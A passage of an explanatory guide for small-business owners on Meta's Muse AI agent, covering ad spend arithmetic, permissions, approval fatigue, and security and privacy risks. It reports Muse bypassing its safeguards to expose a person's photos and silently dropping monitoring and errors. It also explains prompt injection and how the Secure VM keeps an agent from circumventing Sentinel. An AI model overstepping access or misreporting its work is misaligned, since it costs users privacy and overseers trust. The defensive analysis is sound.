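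A restyled photo can also mislead customers. If it makes a candle look twice as big, they will expect one that size, so someone has to compare the picture with the product.

Meta has one advantage in making ads. EMARKETER's *Meta brings Muse Image to Instagram and WhatsApp* notes that it could combine data on what it creates with data on how people respond, which competitors without a similar platform can't easily match. That might make its drafts better at getting attention. EMARKETER still advises brands to test AI-generated ads.

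### The Ads AI Connectors

Meta gave AI agents access to its advertising system before it launched Muse. On 29 April 2026 it released the Ads AI Connectors as an open beta, a public trial version. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* describes them as integrations for "third-party AI clients", meaning agents from other companies, such as Claude and ChatGPT. Agents can connect through a server that Meta runs using the Model Context Protocol, or through a tool that developers and agents operate with typed commands.

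PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon launched their servers mainly for reading data, while Meta's server let agents create and edit campaigns from the first day. Meta opened its server in July to any developer with their own Meta app, according to Levitan and Patel's *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (2026).

New campaigns created through Muse probably start paused in Ads Manager, Meta's site for running ads. Cross reported that they do, and that the owner must activate them manually. Meta's *Ad creation and management* doesn't mention Muse, but it confirms that new campaigns and ads created through the connectors start paused and that the AI client asks for confirmation before activating them. Cross writes that Muse uses the connectors' tools, and if so, the same default should apply to it. Starting campaigns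 paused would also fit Meta's promise that Muse won't spend money without approval.

The word "manually" is more doubtful. Meta's list includes a tool that activates a paused campaign and starts spending its budget, so an agent could launch the campaign after the owner types "yes" in the chat. An owner who expects to review the campaign in Ads Manager first may not get the chance. The pause also applies only to new campaigns. Another tool edits campaigns that are already running, so an agent could raise a live budget from $10 a day to $100 without triggering a pause.

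Setting up ads with typed commands could lead to mistakes. In *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026), the developer creates a campaign with a goal, an ad set with an audience, and the ad that people will see, then switches each of them on. The example campaign has a daily budget of 50.00, which the developer enters as 5000 because the tool counts in hundredths. An owner asked to approve "5000" should check whether it means $50 or $5,000. The tool can also suppress all its confirmation prompts so that it can run unattended, which makes sense for a software team with its own checks but much less for a shop.

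Levitan and Patel describe rules that advertisers can set to let an agent read an account's results but not change its budgets, campaigns or ads. It isn't clear whether these rules apply to Muse. If they do, a shop that only wants an analysis could use them to prevent expensive mistakes.

Frequent changes to ads can do harm even when each one looks sensible. PPC Land explains that Meta's system has a learning phase, which typically lasts for 50 "optimization events", the results that the advertiser wants, such as purchases. A substantial change to the budget, audience or content can restart the phase. If the gift shop gets ten orders for every $300 it spends, it needs about $1,500 of advertising to reach 50, and it might never get there if an agent adjusts the ads every few days. A Meta employee advised advertisers to remind their agents about the learning phase. Owners could tell Muse to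 make its suggestions together once a month.

### $300 of ads and ten orders

Suppose the gift shop sells a $60 box with two candles and two bars of soap. The contents cost $36, which leaves $24 of gross profit, or a gross margin of 40%. The shop spends $50 a day on ads for six days, and Meta attributes ten orders to the ads.

Return on ad spend is the sales revenue credited to an ad divided by what the ad cost:

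$600 ÷ $300 = 2.0

A shop that spends $300 on ads and makes $600 in sales from them has a return on ad spend of 2. If its gross margin is 40%, those sales bring in $240 of gross profit, so the shop loses $60 after paying for the ads. To break even, it needs a return on ad spend of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. A shop with a 60% margin would break even at about 1.7, and one with a 20% margin would need 5.

Muse could be more useful than an ordinary advertising report because it can also use the shop's cost records, but the owner may have to ask it to. "Highest performing" in Meta's suggested prompt could mean the most clicks, the most sales or the highest return on ad spend. A better question is "Which ads brought in more gross profit than they cost?"

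### Would the customers have bought anyway?

The actual loss may be larger than $60. Meta uses an attribution rule to credit orders to ads, such as counting any order placed within seven days of a click. This can include orders that customers would have placed without the ad. Someone who buys a gift box every December might click an ad because it's the quickest way to the shop's website.

The orders that wouldn't have happened without the ads are called incremental. If only six of the ten were incremental, the campaign looks much worse:

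| | Orders credited to the ads | Orders the ads caused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of orders | 10 | 6 |
| Sales | $600 | $360 |
| Return on ad spend | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Gross profit | $240 | $144 |
| Result after paying for the ads | −$60 | −$156 |

Attribution can also miss sales that the ad caused. A customer might see the ad, walk past the shop a month later and buy a box with cash, and Meta would have no way to connect the sale to the ad. The campaign could also pay off later if the six customers were new. The shop would recover the $156 once they had placed, on average, a little over one more order each. Muse could check in Shopify whether they ordered again.

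The best way to measure incremental orders is a conversion lift study. It randomly divides people into a group that can see the ads and a group that can't, then compares how much each group buys. Meta says an agent can set up these studies through the connectors, along with A/B tests. An A/B test only compares two ads with each other, so it can't show whether either is worth running.

A small shop gets too few orders to measure the effect of its ads reliably. If 10,000 people who can see the ads place ten orders and another 10,000 who can't see them place four, the ads appear to have produced six incremental orders. But even if the ads had no effect, the first group would be at least this far ahead by chance about 9% of the time. With four times as many people and orders, the counts would be 40 and 16, and that probability would fall to about one in 1,000. The larger study would need $1,200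 of ads, and the shop would lose $624 on them before learning that they were unprofitable.

A cheaper option is to switch the ads off for two weeks and see whether total orders fall. This gives weaker evidence, since the weather or a holiday could also change sales, but repeating the test a few times would strengthen it. It is still better than relying on the credited orders alone.

### Experiments with AI-made ads

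Researchers have run large experiments on AI-written ads, though not on Muse. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a ten-week test of a model that Meta had trained on how well earlier ads performed. The researchers randomly gave nearly 35,000 advertisers either this model or an older one that had learned by imitating good ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions. Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click).

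That is good evidence that performance data can improve ad text. It doesn't show that AI writes better ads than people do, because both groups had an AI model. The gain is also small for a shop like this one. If 6.7% more clicks brought 6.7% more orders at the same cost, the gift shop would get about two-thirds of an extra order, worth $16 in gross profit, and would still lose money.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned more than 2,200 participants to work with either another person or an AI agent, and the teams made about 11,000 ads for a think tank. Participants with an AI partner produced at least 50% more ads per person and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. They then ran a sample as real ads, which people saw about five million times. Overall, the ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

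Muse may help with advertising mainly by saving time rather than by producing better ads. That should still please an owner who would otherwise spend an evening writing them. It seems sensible to let Muse write the text but use the shop's own photos.

Much less evidence exists on agents that manage campaigns. AdManage, which sells advertising software, tried the connectors on an account with 270 ads. Its co-founder told Levitan and Patel that the agent found every ad in 2.4 seconds and gave five recommendations in under five seconds. AdManage didn't report whether following the recommendations made any money.

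### Meta sells the ads

Meta earned $300 from the gift shop's campaign, even though the shop lost at least $60 on it. Meta makes its money from advertising, as Axios noted in its report on the company's Mac app. So an owner who asks Muse whether to spend more on Facebook ads is asking an agent owned by the company that sells them.

Muse could give biased advice even if all its figures are correct. It could report the return on ad spend but leave out the profit, or suggest improvements to a campaign that the owner should stop. It could also overlook alternatives that earn Meta nothing, such as emailing everyone who bought a gift box last Christmas.

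Meta already gives advertisers automated advice of this kind. Its opportunity score rates how well optimized a campaign is on a scale from 0 to 100 and comes with recommended changes, according to Marketing Dive. Meta's *Opportunity Score and Recommendations* presents the score as a way to find and adopt best practices. A high score doesn't mean the ads are profitable, and the gift shop could follow every recommendation and still lose money on each box.

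Meta's interests are arguably closer to the owner's than this suggests. A shop that loses money on its first campaign may never run another, whereas a shop that profits might spend $300 every month. Meta should therefore want Muse to plan profitable ads, as long as owners can tell whether their ads are profitable. An owner who wrongly assumes that a return on ad spend of 2.0 means a profit could spend years paying for ads that lose money.

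Meta's best answer to the conflict is that it lets others check its advice. Advertisers can run lift studies and connect another company's agent to the same ad account. In its April announcement, reprinted in Digital Terminal's *Meta Launches Ads AI Connectors for Seamless Campaign Control Without Coding*, Meta even recommends outside AI tools for comparing results across advertising platforms. A shop owner can ask Claude for a second opinion on Muse's plan, which should make consistently bad advice easier to spot.

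But the second agent would still get its advertising figures from Meta. PPC Land reports that a whistleblower complaint in August 2025 alleged that Meta had inflated the return on ad spend for its Shops ads by 17% to 19% by counting shipping fees and taxes as revenue. Meta disputed the figure. If the gift shop's reported return of 2.0 were inflated by that much, the real return would be about 1.7. The owner can check for this by comparing the revenue Meta reports for the ten orders with what Shopify recorded for the products alone.

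It is unknown whether Muse recommends more advertising than an independent adviser would. An owner could get some idea by giving Muse and another agent the same records and asking each for next month's ad budget, making clear that zero is an acceptable answer. An agent's answer to the same question can vary, so it's worth asking each one several times. If Muse keeps suggesting $500 and the other agent keeps suggesting nothing, the owner can ask Muse to estimate how many extra orders the ads would bring in. At $24 of gross profit per box, it would take at least 21 to cover the $500.

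## Permissions and approvals

Muse can recommend an ad budget, but it isn't supposed to spend the money until the owner agrees. How much this protects a shop depends on when Muse must request approval and whether the owner reads the request before approving it.

### One email to a supplier

In the cash-flow example, the gift shop was heading for a $300 shortfall on the 15th, partly because it owed its candle supplier $7,000 on the 10th. Suppose Muse suggests paying $1,000 of that two weeks late and drafts an email asking the supplier to agree.

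At this point the email is only text on the Secure VM. To send it, Muse has to go through Sentinel, a separate agent on the same machine. As Axios reported, Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) adds that Sentinel asks the user only if it can't find an existing policy that authorizes the action.

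A policy here is a rule about what Muse may do, set by either the user or the system. Muse could hardly work without the system's rules, because researching 30 hotels might mean opening hundreds of web pages, and few users would want to approve each one.

For the email to the supplier, the three outcomes would probably look like this:

| What the owner has set | What Sentinel does |
| --- | --- |
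| Muse may read email but not send it | Blocks the email |
| Muse may send email, with no rule that covers this message | Asks the owner |
| Muse may email this supplier about payments until the end of the month | Allows the email, if Meta lets owners set such a rule |

Sentinel sends approval requests straight to the owner, without passing them through Muse's language model. Meta designed it this way because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in a web page, email or file. A planted instruction might lead Muse to send the shop's customer list to a stranger and describe it to the owner as a sales report. Because the approval request bypasses the model, it can show the owner where the message is really going.

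If the owner approves, Sentinel releases the message, the email service delivers it to the supplier, and Muse adds it to its record of actions. The owner can't take the email back after it is delivered.

### What the Secure VM separates

According to Sheasha, Meta built the system assuming that Muse may be under attack. Sheasha describes the Secure VM as two isolated areas on one computer. Muse works in one, the runtime cell, along with the user's working files and the programs it runs. The security services and the more sensitive data are outside the cell.

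Muse can have full administrator rights inside the cell, but outside it the operating system treats Muse as an ordinary user. An attacker who took control of Muse could therefore wreck the files in the cell, but shouldn't be able to switch off Sentinel. Muse also can't change the computer's network settings, which it might otherwise use to get around Sentinel.

Another program outside the cell checks the language model's inputs and outputs. It uses its own AI models, partly to detect prompt injections, so detection doesn't depend on Muse alone.

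All of this is Meta's description of its design at launch, but Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reports a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's VM.

Isolation also does little to stop ordinary mistakes. If the owner has let Muse change prices in Shopify and Muse sets a $20 candle to $2, the wrong price leaves the VM through a connection the owner opened on purpose. Either Sentinel or the owner has to stop the change.

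### Passwords and payment cards

Muse can use stored logins for connected services without seeing them. According to Meta's launch post (Meta, 2026), the same is true of passwords that people type into the VM's browser.

Sheasha says the agent doesn't see "real credentials", which suggests a common method in which the agent works with a placeholder and a program outside the cell swaps in the real password or access token as the request leaves. An attacker who tricked Muse into revealing everything it has would then get only the placeholder.

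This probably doesn't help with passwords in ordinary messages. If the owner once emailed the Shopify password to an employee, Muse can read it like any other text in the inbox. It makes sense to find and delete such emails before connecting an inbox.

For purchases, Stripe's Link creates a card number that works only once, so a seller who keeps the number can't charge it again. But this doesn't prevent bad purchases. If Muse orders 5,000 packaging boxes at 50 cents each instead of 500, the charge will go through for $2,500 instead of $250. Link offers free returns on eligible purchases, though these may not cover business supplies.

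Hiding an account's password from Muse doesn't limit what Muse can do with the account. Muse can change every price in a Shopify shop without knowing the password if its permissions allow it, so the permissions matter more than whether the password is hidden.

### Limiting what Muse may do

Axios reported that users can limit a permission to a particular service, task, transaction or period of time. The examples below are invented, and Muse's actual settings may be less flexible.

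| Limit | Example for the gift shop | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service | Read QuickBooks but change nothing | Muse can see what each employee earns |
| Task | Answer customers' questions about delivery | Muse promises a date the shop can't meet |
| Transaction | Buy 500 boxes once, for up to $250 | The boxes are the wrong size |
| Period | Email the sales report to the bookkeeper every Monday until 31 December | One report includes customers' addresses |

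Some of these limits are much easier for software to enforce than others. Deciding whether an email is "about delivery" takes judgment, while checking that a purchase is under $250 takes only simple arithmetic. For example, a customer who writes that two candles arrived cracked and asks when the new ones will come is asking about both delivery and a replacement. Owners can probably rely more on limits that use amounts, dates and named recipients.

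A time limit is useful because it ends access automatically. An owner who gives Muse extra access for the Christmas rush may well forget to remove it in January.

Permissions are set in two places, the agent's settings and the connected service. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes this for a competing product. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything in an app, while "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking. Neither setting changes the access the app itself has granted.

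When a service offers read-only access at sign-in, choosing it there is safer than relying on Muse's own settings. If the owner refuses write access when signing in to Shopify, Shopify should reject any attempt by Muse to change a price, even if Sentinel wrongly allows it. If the owner grants write access and restricts Muse only in Muse's settings, Sentinel is the only safeguard against an unwanted price change.

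The owner can get help with email without sharing the inbox. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) describes giving Muse its own address, so that the user can forward particular messages to it. The gift shop could forward supplier invoices and keep letters from its lawyer private. But Muse can't flag an urgent email it never received, so the owner would still have to sort the inbox. That removes most of the benefit for a shop that wants help with 60 emails a day, but little of it for one that mainly wants help with invoices.

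### Does advance permission count as approval?

According to Pogorelec, Meta promised at the small-business launch that Muse would not publish, send or spend anything without the user's approval. Three weeks earlier, Axios had reported that Muse needs approval for more sensitive actions but lets "previously authorized, lower-risk tasks" proceed. The two statements are consistent if Meta counts permission given in advance as approval.

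Sentinel's design suggests that advance permission replaces a fresh request for at least some actions. Sentinel requests approval only when it finds no policy, so a rule the owner set last month works as well as approval given today. Permission for a period of time would also be pointless if Muse had to request approval for every action within that period.

It's unclear whether Muse can send an email without asking first. According to Meta's launch post, Muse checks with the user before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. But users also choose whether Muse can send email or only read it. Permission to send might let Muse send emails without asking, or it might only let Muse ask to send them. TechRepublic wrote that such actions "can require" approval, which is weaker than Meta's wording.

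Muse probably asks the owner to approve each email unless the owner has relaxed the rule for that kind of email. That would be reasonable, because a Monday report to the bookkeeper is much less risky than a message telling 400 customers that the shop is closing. But an owner who clicks through the settings quickly could approve hundreds of future emails without realizing it.

An owner can safely test whether approving one email also approves later ones. The owner can ask Muse to send an email to another of their addresses, approve it, and then ask for a second one. If the second email arrives without a new approval request, a standing permission covers it, and the owner should find out how far that permission extends. The result for email may not hold for purchases or posts, so each needs its own test. New ad campaigns start paused, which may add another check.

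Meta's promise also leaves out some harmful actions that don't publish, send or spend anything, such as deleting files. According to Axios, Summer Yue of Meta posted that her OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac. Meta may well treat deletion as sensitive too, since the launch post gives only examples of sensitive actions. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta recommended human confirmation before irreversible actions when it released the Muse Wonder models in October. But a recommendation about how to use a model is weaker than a promise about what Muse will do, so a shop should keep a backup of anything it lets Muse delete.

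### Forty requests a day

If permission given in advance didn't count, the owner would have to answer a lot of requests. Suppose Muse sends 40 requests a day and the owner spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 20 minutes a day, or two hours over a six-day week. In the earlier email example, Muse saved the owner about 27 minutes a day, so answering requests would use up most of that time.

Because nearly every request is fine, a busy owner will probably start to hurry through them, and after a few weeks may approve them without reading. Meta's executives told Axios they were aware of this risk, often called approval fatigue.

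Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approved about 93% of permission requests when the agent used to ask at each turn. That rate alone doesn't show whether users were careless, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if that share were fine. To measure how well people catch an agent's errors, a researcher has to know which requests were wrong, for instance by planting mistakes and counting how many users approve.

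More worryingly, Anthropic also observed that users pay less attention to each approval request as they see more of them. A shop owner who answers requests between customers is unlikely to review them more carefully than a programmer at a desk.

Hurrying isn't always irrational, though. Assume that 1% of Muse's requests contain an error, and that the owner catches 80% of errors by reading and 20% by glancing. Over 25 working days, 40 requests a day come to 1,000:

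| | 30 seconds per request | 3 seconds per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent in a month | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Errors caught | 8 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 8 |

Glancing at requests saves the owner seven and a half hours a month but lets six more errors through. If an average error costs the shop $20, those errors cost $120, or $16 for each hour saved, which many owners would accept. If an average error costs $500, the six errors cost $3,000. Once glancing has become a habit, the owner will probably glance at the requests where errors are expensive too.

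Reducing the number of requests would help more than resolving to read each one carefully. If 30 of the 40 are harmless, such as saving a draft to Dropbox, the owner could permit those in advance and spend a full minute on each of the other ten. The review would take half as long as before, and each risky request would get twice as much time. This is roughly Meta's approach, and Anthropic has also moved toward automating the safer approvals. It works only if someone has sorted the requests well, because the owner will no longer see the 30 permitted in advance.

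Approving requests as a group saves time, but one mistake can affect them all. When Muse drafts emails to 30 hotels, approving them all at once saves about 15 minutes, but a wrong price in the shared text would reach every hotel. The owner could approve three first, wait for the replies and then send the rest.

Owners can also count how often they reject a request. If 1% of requests contain errors, the chance that 200 in a row contain none is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134). An owner who has approved 200 in a row may have an unusually accurate agent, but more likely has missed something. Carefully checking ten approved actions from Muse's record each Friday would give a better idea of which is true.

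### What the owner can see before approving

Even an owner who reads every word can only check what is on the screen. Suppose Muse counted the shop's $1,000 rent twice in the cash forecast because QuickBooks lists it both as a bill and as a regular payment. The real balance on the 15th would then be $700, with no shortfall. But the email to the candle supplier is polite, goes to the right address and gives the correct amount of the bill, so the owner approves it and uses up the supplier's goodwill unnecessarily.

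| Error | Can the owner see it in the email? | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The email is addressed to the soap maker | Yes | The address line |
| It asks for two months instead of two weeks | Yes | The text |
| It gives the bill as $700 instead of $7,000 | Only if the owner remembers the bill | The bill in QuickBooks |
| Muse counted the rent twice | No | The list of payments in the forecast |

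Meta acknowledged in October that its Muse Wonder models make errors in multi-step reasoning, as Pogorelec reported. Human confirmation is a poor way to catch this kind of error because it comes at the last step. The mistake with the rent happened several steps earlier, and each later step was correct.

For emails like this one, the owner can ask Muse to list the payments it counted and the balance it expects on the 15th. Two rent payments are easy to notice in a list of six. The list should come from QuickBooks rather than Muse's own account of what it did, since a language model's explanation may not match its actual steps. Checking the list might take two minutes, which is too long for 40 requests a day but reasonable for the few that involve thousands of dollars or a supplier the shop can't replace.

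## Security flaws and the privacy of business data

Approvals can stop Muse from sending the wrong email, but they may do little against an attacker who gets into the owner's account or Muse's cloud computer. The gift shop's Muse might have access to employees' wages in QuickBooks, customers' addresses in Shopify, letters from the shop's lawyer and an ad account that can spend money. A thief who takes over Muse could get everything Muse can reach, not just the books that a stolen QuickBooks password would expose. The owner also has to trust Meta, because copies of these records end up on Meta's computers.

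### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a document for an agent to follow. This works because a language model receives the owner's request and the document as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts come from the owner.

Telling Muse to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't solve this, because much of a shop's ordinary mail consists of instructions. A supplier asks for payment by the 10th, or a customer asks the shop to change a delivery address. The owner wants Muse to act on some of these requests, so it has to judge which are genuine.

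According to Sheasha, Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection. Meta also runs a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. Meta takes the problem seriously, but owners can't tell from the size of the reward how often such attacks succeed.

Even a good defense leaves some risk. Suppose a shop receives one planted instruction a week and Muse resists 99% of them. The chance that Muse follows at least one within a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41). Most shops probably receive far fewer, and Sentinel might still block the resulting action. The owner can also limit the damage in advance by not giving Muse access to the books, so that it can't leak them.

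### What Meta's own staff found

Meta's employees found the first problems while testing Muse. On launch day, the Reuters reporter Katie Paul described their internal posts, some from that same week. When someone asked about the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, the agent got around its safeguards and exposed a person's iCloud photos. Paul doesn't say who saw them. Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them and sometimes turned off the monitoring for no apparent reason. Meta didn't respond to Paul's questions about these incidents.

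The photo incident is more worrying for a shop because it apparently involved no attacker. The agent went further than it should have while trying to answer a harmless question. An agent looking for an employee's phone number could do the same with a payroll file.

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work let it "hit the minimum bar we needed to". Security that is adequate for planning a holiday may not be adequate for handling a firm's payroll.

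A more serious set of flaws became public on 5 October. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, on the news site 404 Media, that in the weeks before launch Meta's engineers had found several flaws that could let someone break out of a virtual machine. At least one could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive internal Meta databases. Someone who breaks out may also be able to reach other users' machines, which is the bigger danger for a shop.

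The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it. According to an internal post, this push began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on 8 September, so some of the work probably continued after people had begun to connect their accounts.

Meta's staff found these flaws before the public could use Muse, and Koebler reports no theft of customers' data. He notes that a rush like this isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch. An anonymous Meta source called the protections "half-baked" and claimed that many senior engineers consider a massive data breach inevitable. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. The internal documents are good evidence that the flaws existed, but one unnamed employee's account of what colleagues expect is much weaker evidence of a future breach.

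### Flaws that outside researchers found

On 17 September, Meta released a Mac app that can, with the user's permission, read local files, messages, notes and calendars. Four days later, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a zero-day in it, meaning a flaw that becomes known before its maker has a fix. Malicious software already running on a user's Mac could have used the flaw to take control of that person's Muse, according to Columbus (2026) in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. Wardle demonstrated this by using a compromised Muse to get the location of a linked iPhone. Columbus mentions no victims.

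Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. An attacker couldn't have used the flaw remotely without first getting access to the Mac, as Meta's David Singleton emphasized, but Wardle pointed out that criminals can trick people into giving them that access. The flaw didn't defeat the protections of the Secure VM in Meta's cloud. A shop whose staff share a Mac has more reason to worry about flaws like this than an owner with a private laptop, but it could use Muse on the owner's phone instead.

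The next flaw did concern the Secure VM. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) summarizes an article by The Information, which had seen an internal Meta incident report. An outside researcher had reported a flaw through Meta's bug bounty program that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact.

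Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. It didn't immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and Reuters doesn't say whether anyone had exploited the flaw or whether Meta had fixed it. A warning may help new users decide what to connect, but it doesn't protect records that Muse already has.

On 24 November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers at NebuSec had found a chain of flaws that could let a malicious web page expose a user's private chats.

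Muse isn't necessarily less secure than its competitors, even though this is a lot of flaws for a product less than three months old. Researchers look hardest at popular products, and Meta pays up to $300,000 for reports of the worst flaws, so an equally secure agent that got less scrutiny would have fewer known flaws.

### When employees connect their own Muse

Each user can see a record of what their own agent has done, but Columbus found no equivalent for the user's employer. Meta's launch documents didn't describe a console for administrators, a way to send Muse's activity to security monitoring software, or a link to tools that stop confidential data from leaving a company. Meta didn't respond to VentureBeat, which published the article a week before Muse for Small Business launched. Owners may want to check whether Meta has added any of these features since.

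A shop with five employees wouldn't have security monitoring software. The bookkeeper, a shop assistant and a part-timer might each connect some of the shop's accounts to their own Muse, and the owner would have no single list of what those agents can access.

This takes very little skill. In VentureBeat's test, Muse built a working app for tracking deals from seven plain-language requests, and in a separate trial it added a row to a live Google Sheet in nine seconds. VentureBeat used a personal Google account, so the test doesn't show whether a company's controls would have detected this. For most shops, employees who connect the customer list to save an hour's work are probably a more common problem than hackers.

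How the owner can find and end such a connection depends on how the employee made it:

| How the employee gave Muse access | Where the owner can look | How to end the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed in to Shopify through OAuth | Shopify's list of connected apps | Remove Muse from the list |
| Pasted in an API key for the booking system | The booking system's list of keys | Revoke the key |
| Typed a shared password into Muse's browser | The account's login history, if it has one | Change the password and log out all devices |
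| Forwarded emails to Muse's own address | Forwarding rules and sent mail | Turn off the forwarding |

API keys are especially easy to miss. As Columbus explains, a key that an employee gives to Muse doesn't create an OAuth permission, so someone who checks only the list of connected apps won't see the key.

Ending the access also doesn't retrieve the data Muse has already copied. If the part-timer leaves in January, the shop's customer list may still be on the part-timer's virtual machine, which the owner can't inspect. It's therefore much better to agree on who may connect what before anyone connects anything. Separate logins help too, because an employee's Muse can reach only what the employee's login allows, such as today's orders rather than the past five years of them.

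### Advertising and model training

According to Meta, Muse doesn't share people's conversations or the data in their VM with Meta's ad systems. Since Muse stores data from connected services in the VM, this promise should also cover a shop's sales and bookkeeping records. The promise is stricter than Meta's general policy. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes how Facebook extended its privacy policy to Meta's AI features, including people's prompts and the responses they receive.

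The promise doesn't cover data that reaches Meta in other ways. Shops on Shopify can already share their visitors' activity with Meta for advertising. Shopify's *Facebook data sharing* lists searches, additions to the cart and completed purchases among the events shared. An owner who has turned this sharing on would keep sending Meta the data after disconnecting Muse, until they changed the separate setting in Shopify.

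Meta's rule on training is looser, as the company can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they opt out. It's unclear whether "interactions" means only the conversation or also the records Muse reads while responding. The difference could be large. The question "Why did packaging cost more this month?" reveals almost nothing about the shop, but Muse's answer might list every supplier and price.

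An owner who doesn't want the business's data used for training should opt out before connecting anything, because it is very hard to remove information from a model after training. Employees who use their own Muse for the shop's work would probably each have to opt out too.

Sheasha adds that Muse sends "limited data" out of the VM for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (technical information about how the system is working). So the records are stored in the Secure VM, but some of their contents have to leave it whenever Muse processes them with the language model.

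### Customers and suppliers as contacts

Some of the data in a shop's accounts is about people who never chose to use Muse. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported that Muse's internal instructions have it map users and their contacts, including people who don't use it, and share anonymized insights across its system. Two days earlier, *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited a Wired report in which security researchers found that the app extracted information about users' personal contacts.

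Muse needs some of this data. It can't draft a sensible reply to the hotel that bought 100 candles without a record of who the hotel's buyer is and what they ordered. Sharing insights more widely is harder to justify, and removing names may not do much to protect a small firm. If a town has only one candle shop, "a candle shop in this town sells to hotels at $20 each" identifies the shop without naming it. It's unclear whether Muse's shared insights ever include business details like these.

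*Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the VPN company Surfshark counted 31 types of data in Muse's privacy disclosures, the second most among the AI apps Surfshark compared. This count is a poor guide to risk because an agent that handles email, calendars and payments will need more types of data than a chatbot, and the count doesn't measure how much of each type Meta collects or how Meta uses it.

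### Keeping and deleting records

Users can disconnect a service at any time and tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. But Meta's launch post gives no retention period. It also doesn't explain whether disconnecting QuickBooks deletes the records Muse has already copied, or whether forgetting a fact deletes the file it came from.

Meta's documents for other products don't establish how long Muse keeps data. In its disclosure for the Meta AI app, Meta says it keeps certain data for as long as it needs it, which it decides case by case. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, noted that Meta's general privacy policy doesn't specify how long it keeps data from AI interactions. ConductAtlas also recorded a change to Meta's Business Tools Terms the day after Muse launched, but the change only added a link to Muse in the page's menu. An owner should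 check Muse's own terms and privacy policy for a retention period and, if neither gives one, ask Meta in writing.

The owner can also test whether Muse has kept QuickBooks data by disconnecting QuickBooks and then asking what the shop spent on packaging in September. If Muse answers correctly, it has kept at least some of the data. Failure to answer is weaker evidence that the data is gone, since a copy could still exist somewhere Muse doesn't search.

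Meta planned to introduce a Confidential VM later in 2026. It would encrypt the user's data and conversations with a key that only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read them. This would remove much of the need to trust Meta, but it wouldn't stop prompt injection, because Muse would still have to read the data to work with it.

### Who answers for customers' data

If someone stole the gift shop's customer list from Muse, the customers would complain to the shop, which could have legal duties toward them even if the flaw was Meta's.

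Under Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, a business stays responsible for personal information it passes to another company for processing. It must ensure, by contract or other means, that the information gets comparable protection. If a breach creates a real risk of significant harm, the business has to report it to the Privacy Commissioner and tell the people affected. The law has no general exemption for small businesses. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own privacy laws for businesses.

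In the United States, the rules depend mostly on the state and the kind of data. California's main privacy law covers businesses that have more than about $26.6 million in yearly revenue or deal in personal data on a large scale, so it probably doesn't apply to the gift shop. But every state has a data breach law, and these laws generally make the business that owns the data responsible for notifying people, even when a supplier lost it. Many of them cover only sensitive details such as Social Security or bank account numbers, so the shop would probably have to notify people if a payroll file were stolen, but might not for a list of candle orders.

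The Federal Trade Commission can also act against businesses that break their own privacy promises. A shop whose website promises never to share customers' details has reason to reread that promise before connecting Shopify to Muse. Shopify already requires merchants who share data with Meta for advertising to make sure customers understand how the shop handles their information, and it makes sense to do the same for Muse.

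Meta remains responsible for its own conduct, but its share of the cost of a breach would depend partly on its contract with the owner. The most useful document to look for is a data-processing agreement, in which Meta would commit to using customers' data only on the shop's behalf. Without one, the owner can still get a lot out of Muse by removing customers' names and addresses from a sales report before sharing it, since Muse can work out whether a product made a profit without those details.

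## How well AI agents run businesses in tests

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Muse on small-business work. A good test would give Muse to a few hundred randomly chosen shops, then compare their profits and owners' working hours with those of similar shops without it. For now, the evidence comes from individual reviews of Muse and from experiments with other agents, some of which ran whole businesses.

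### What people have tried with Muse

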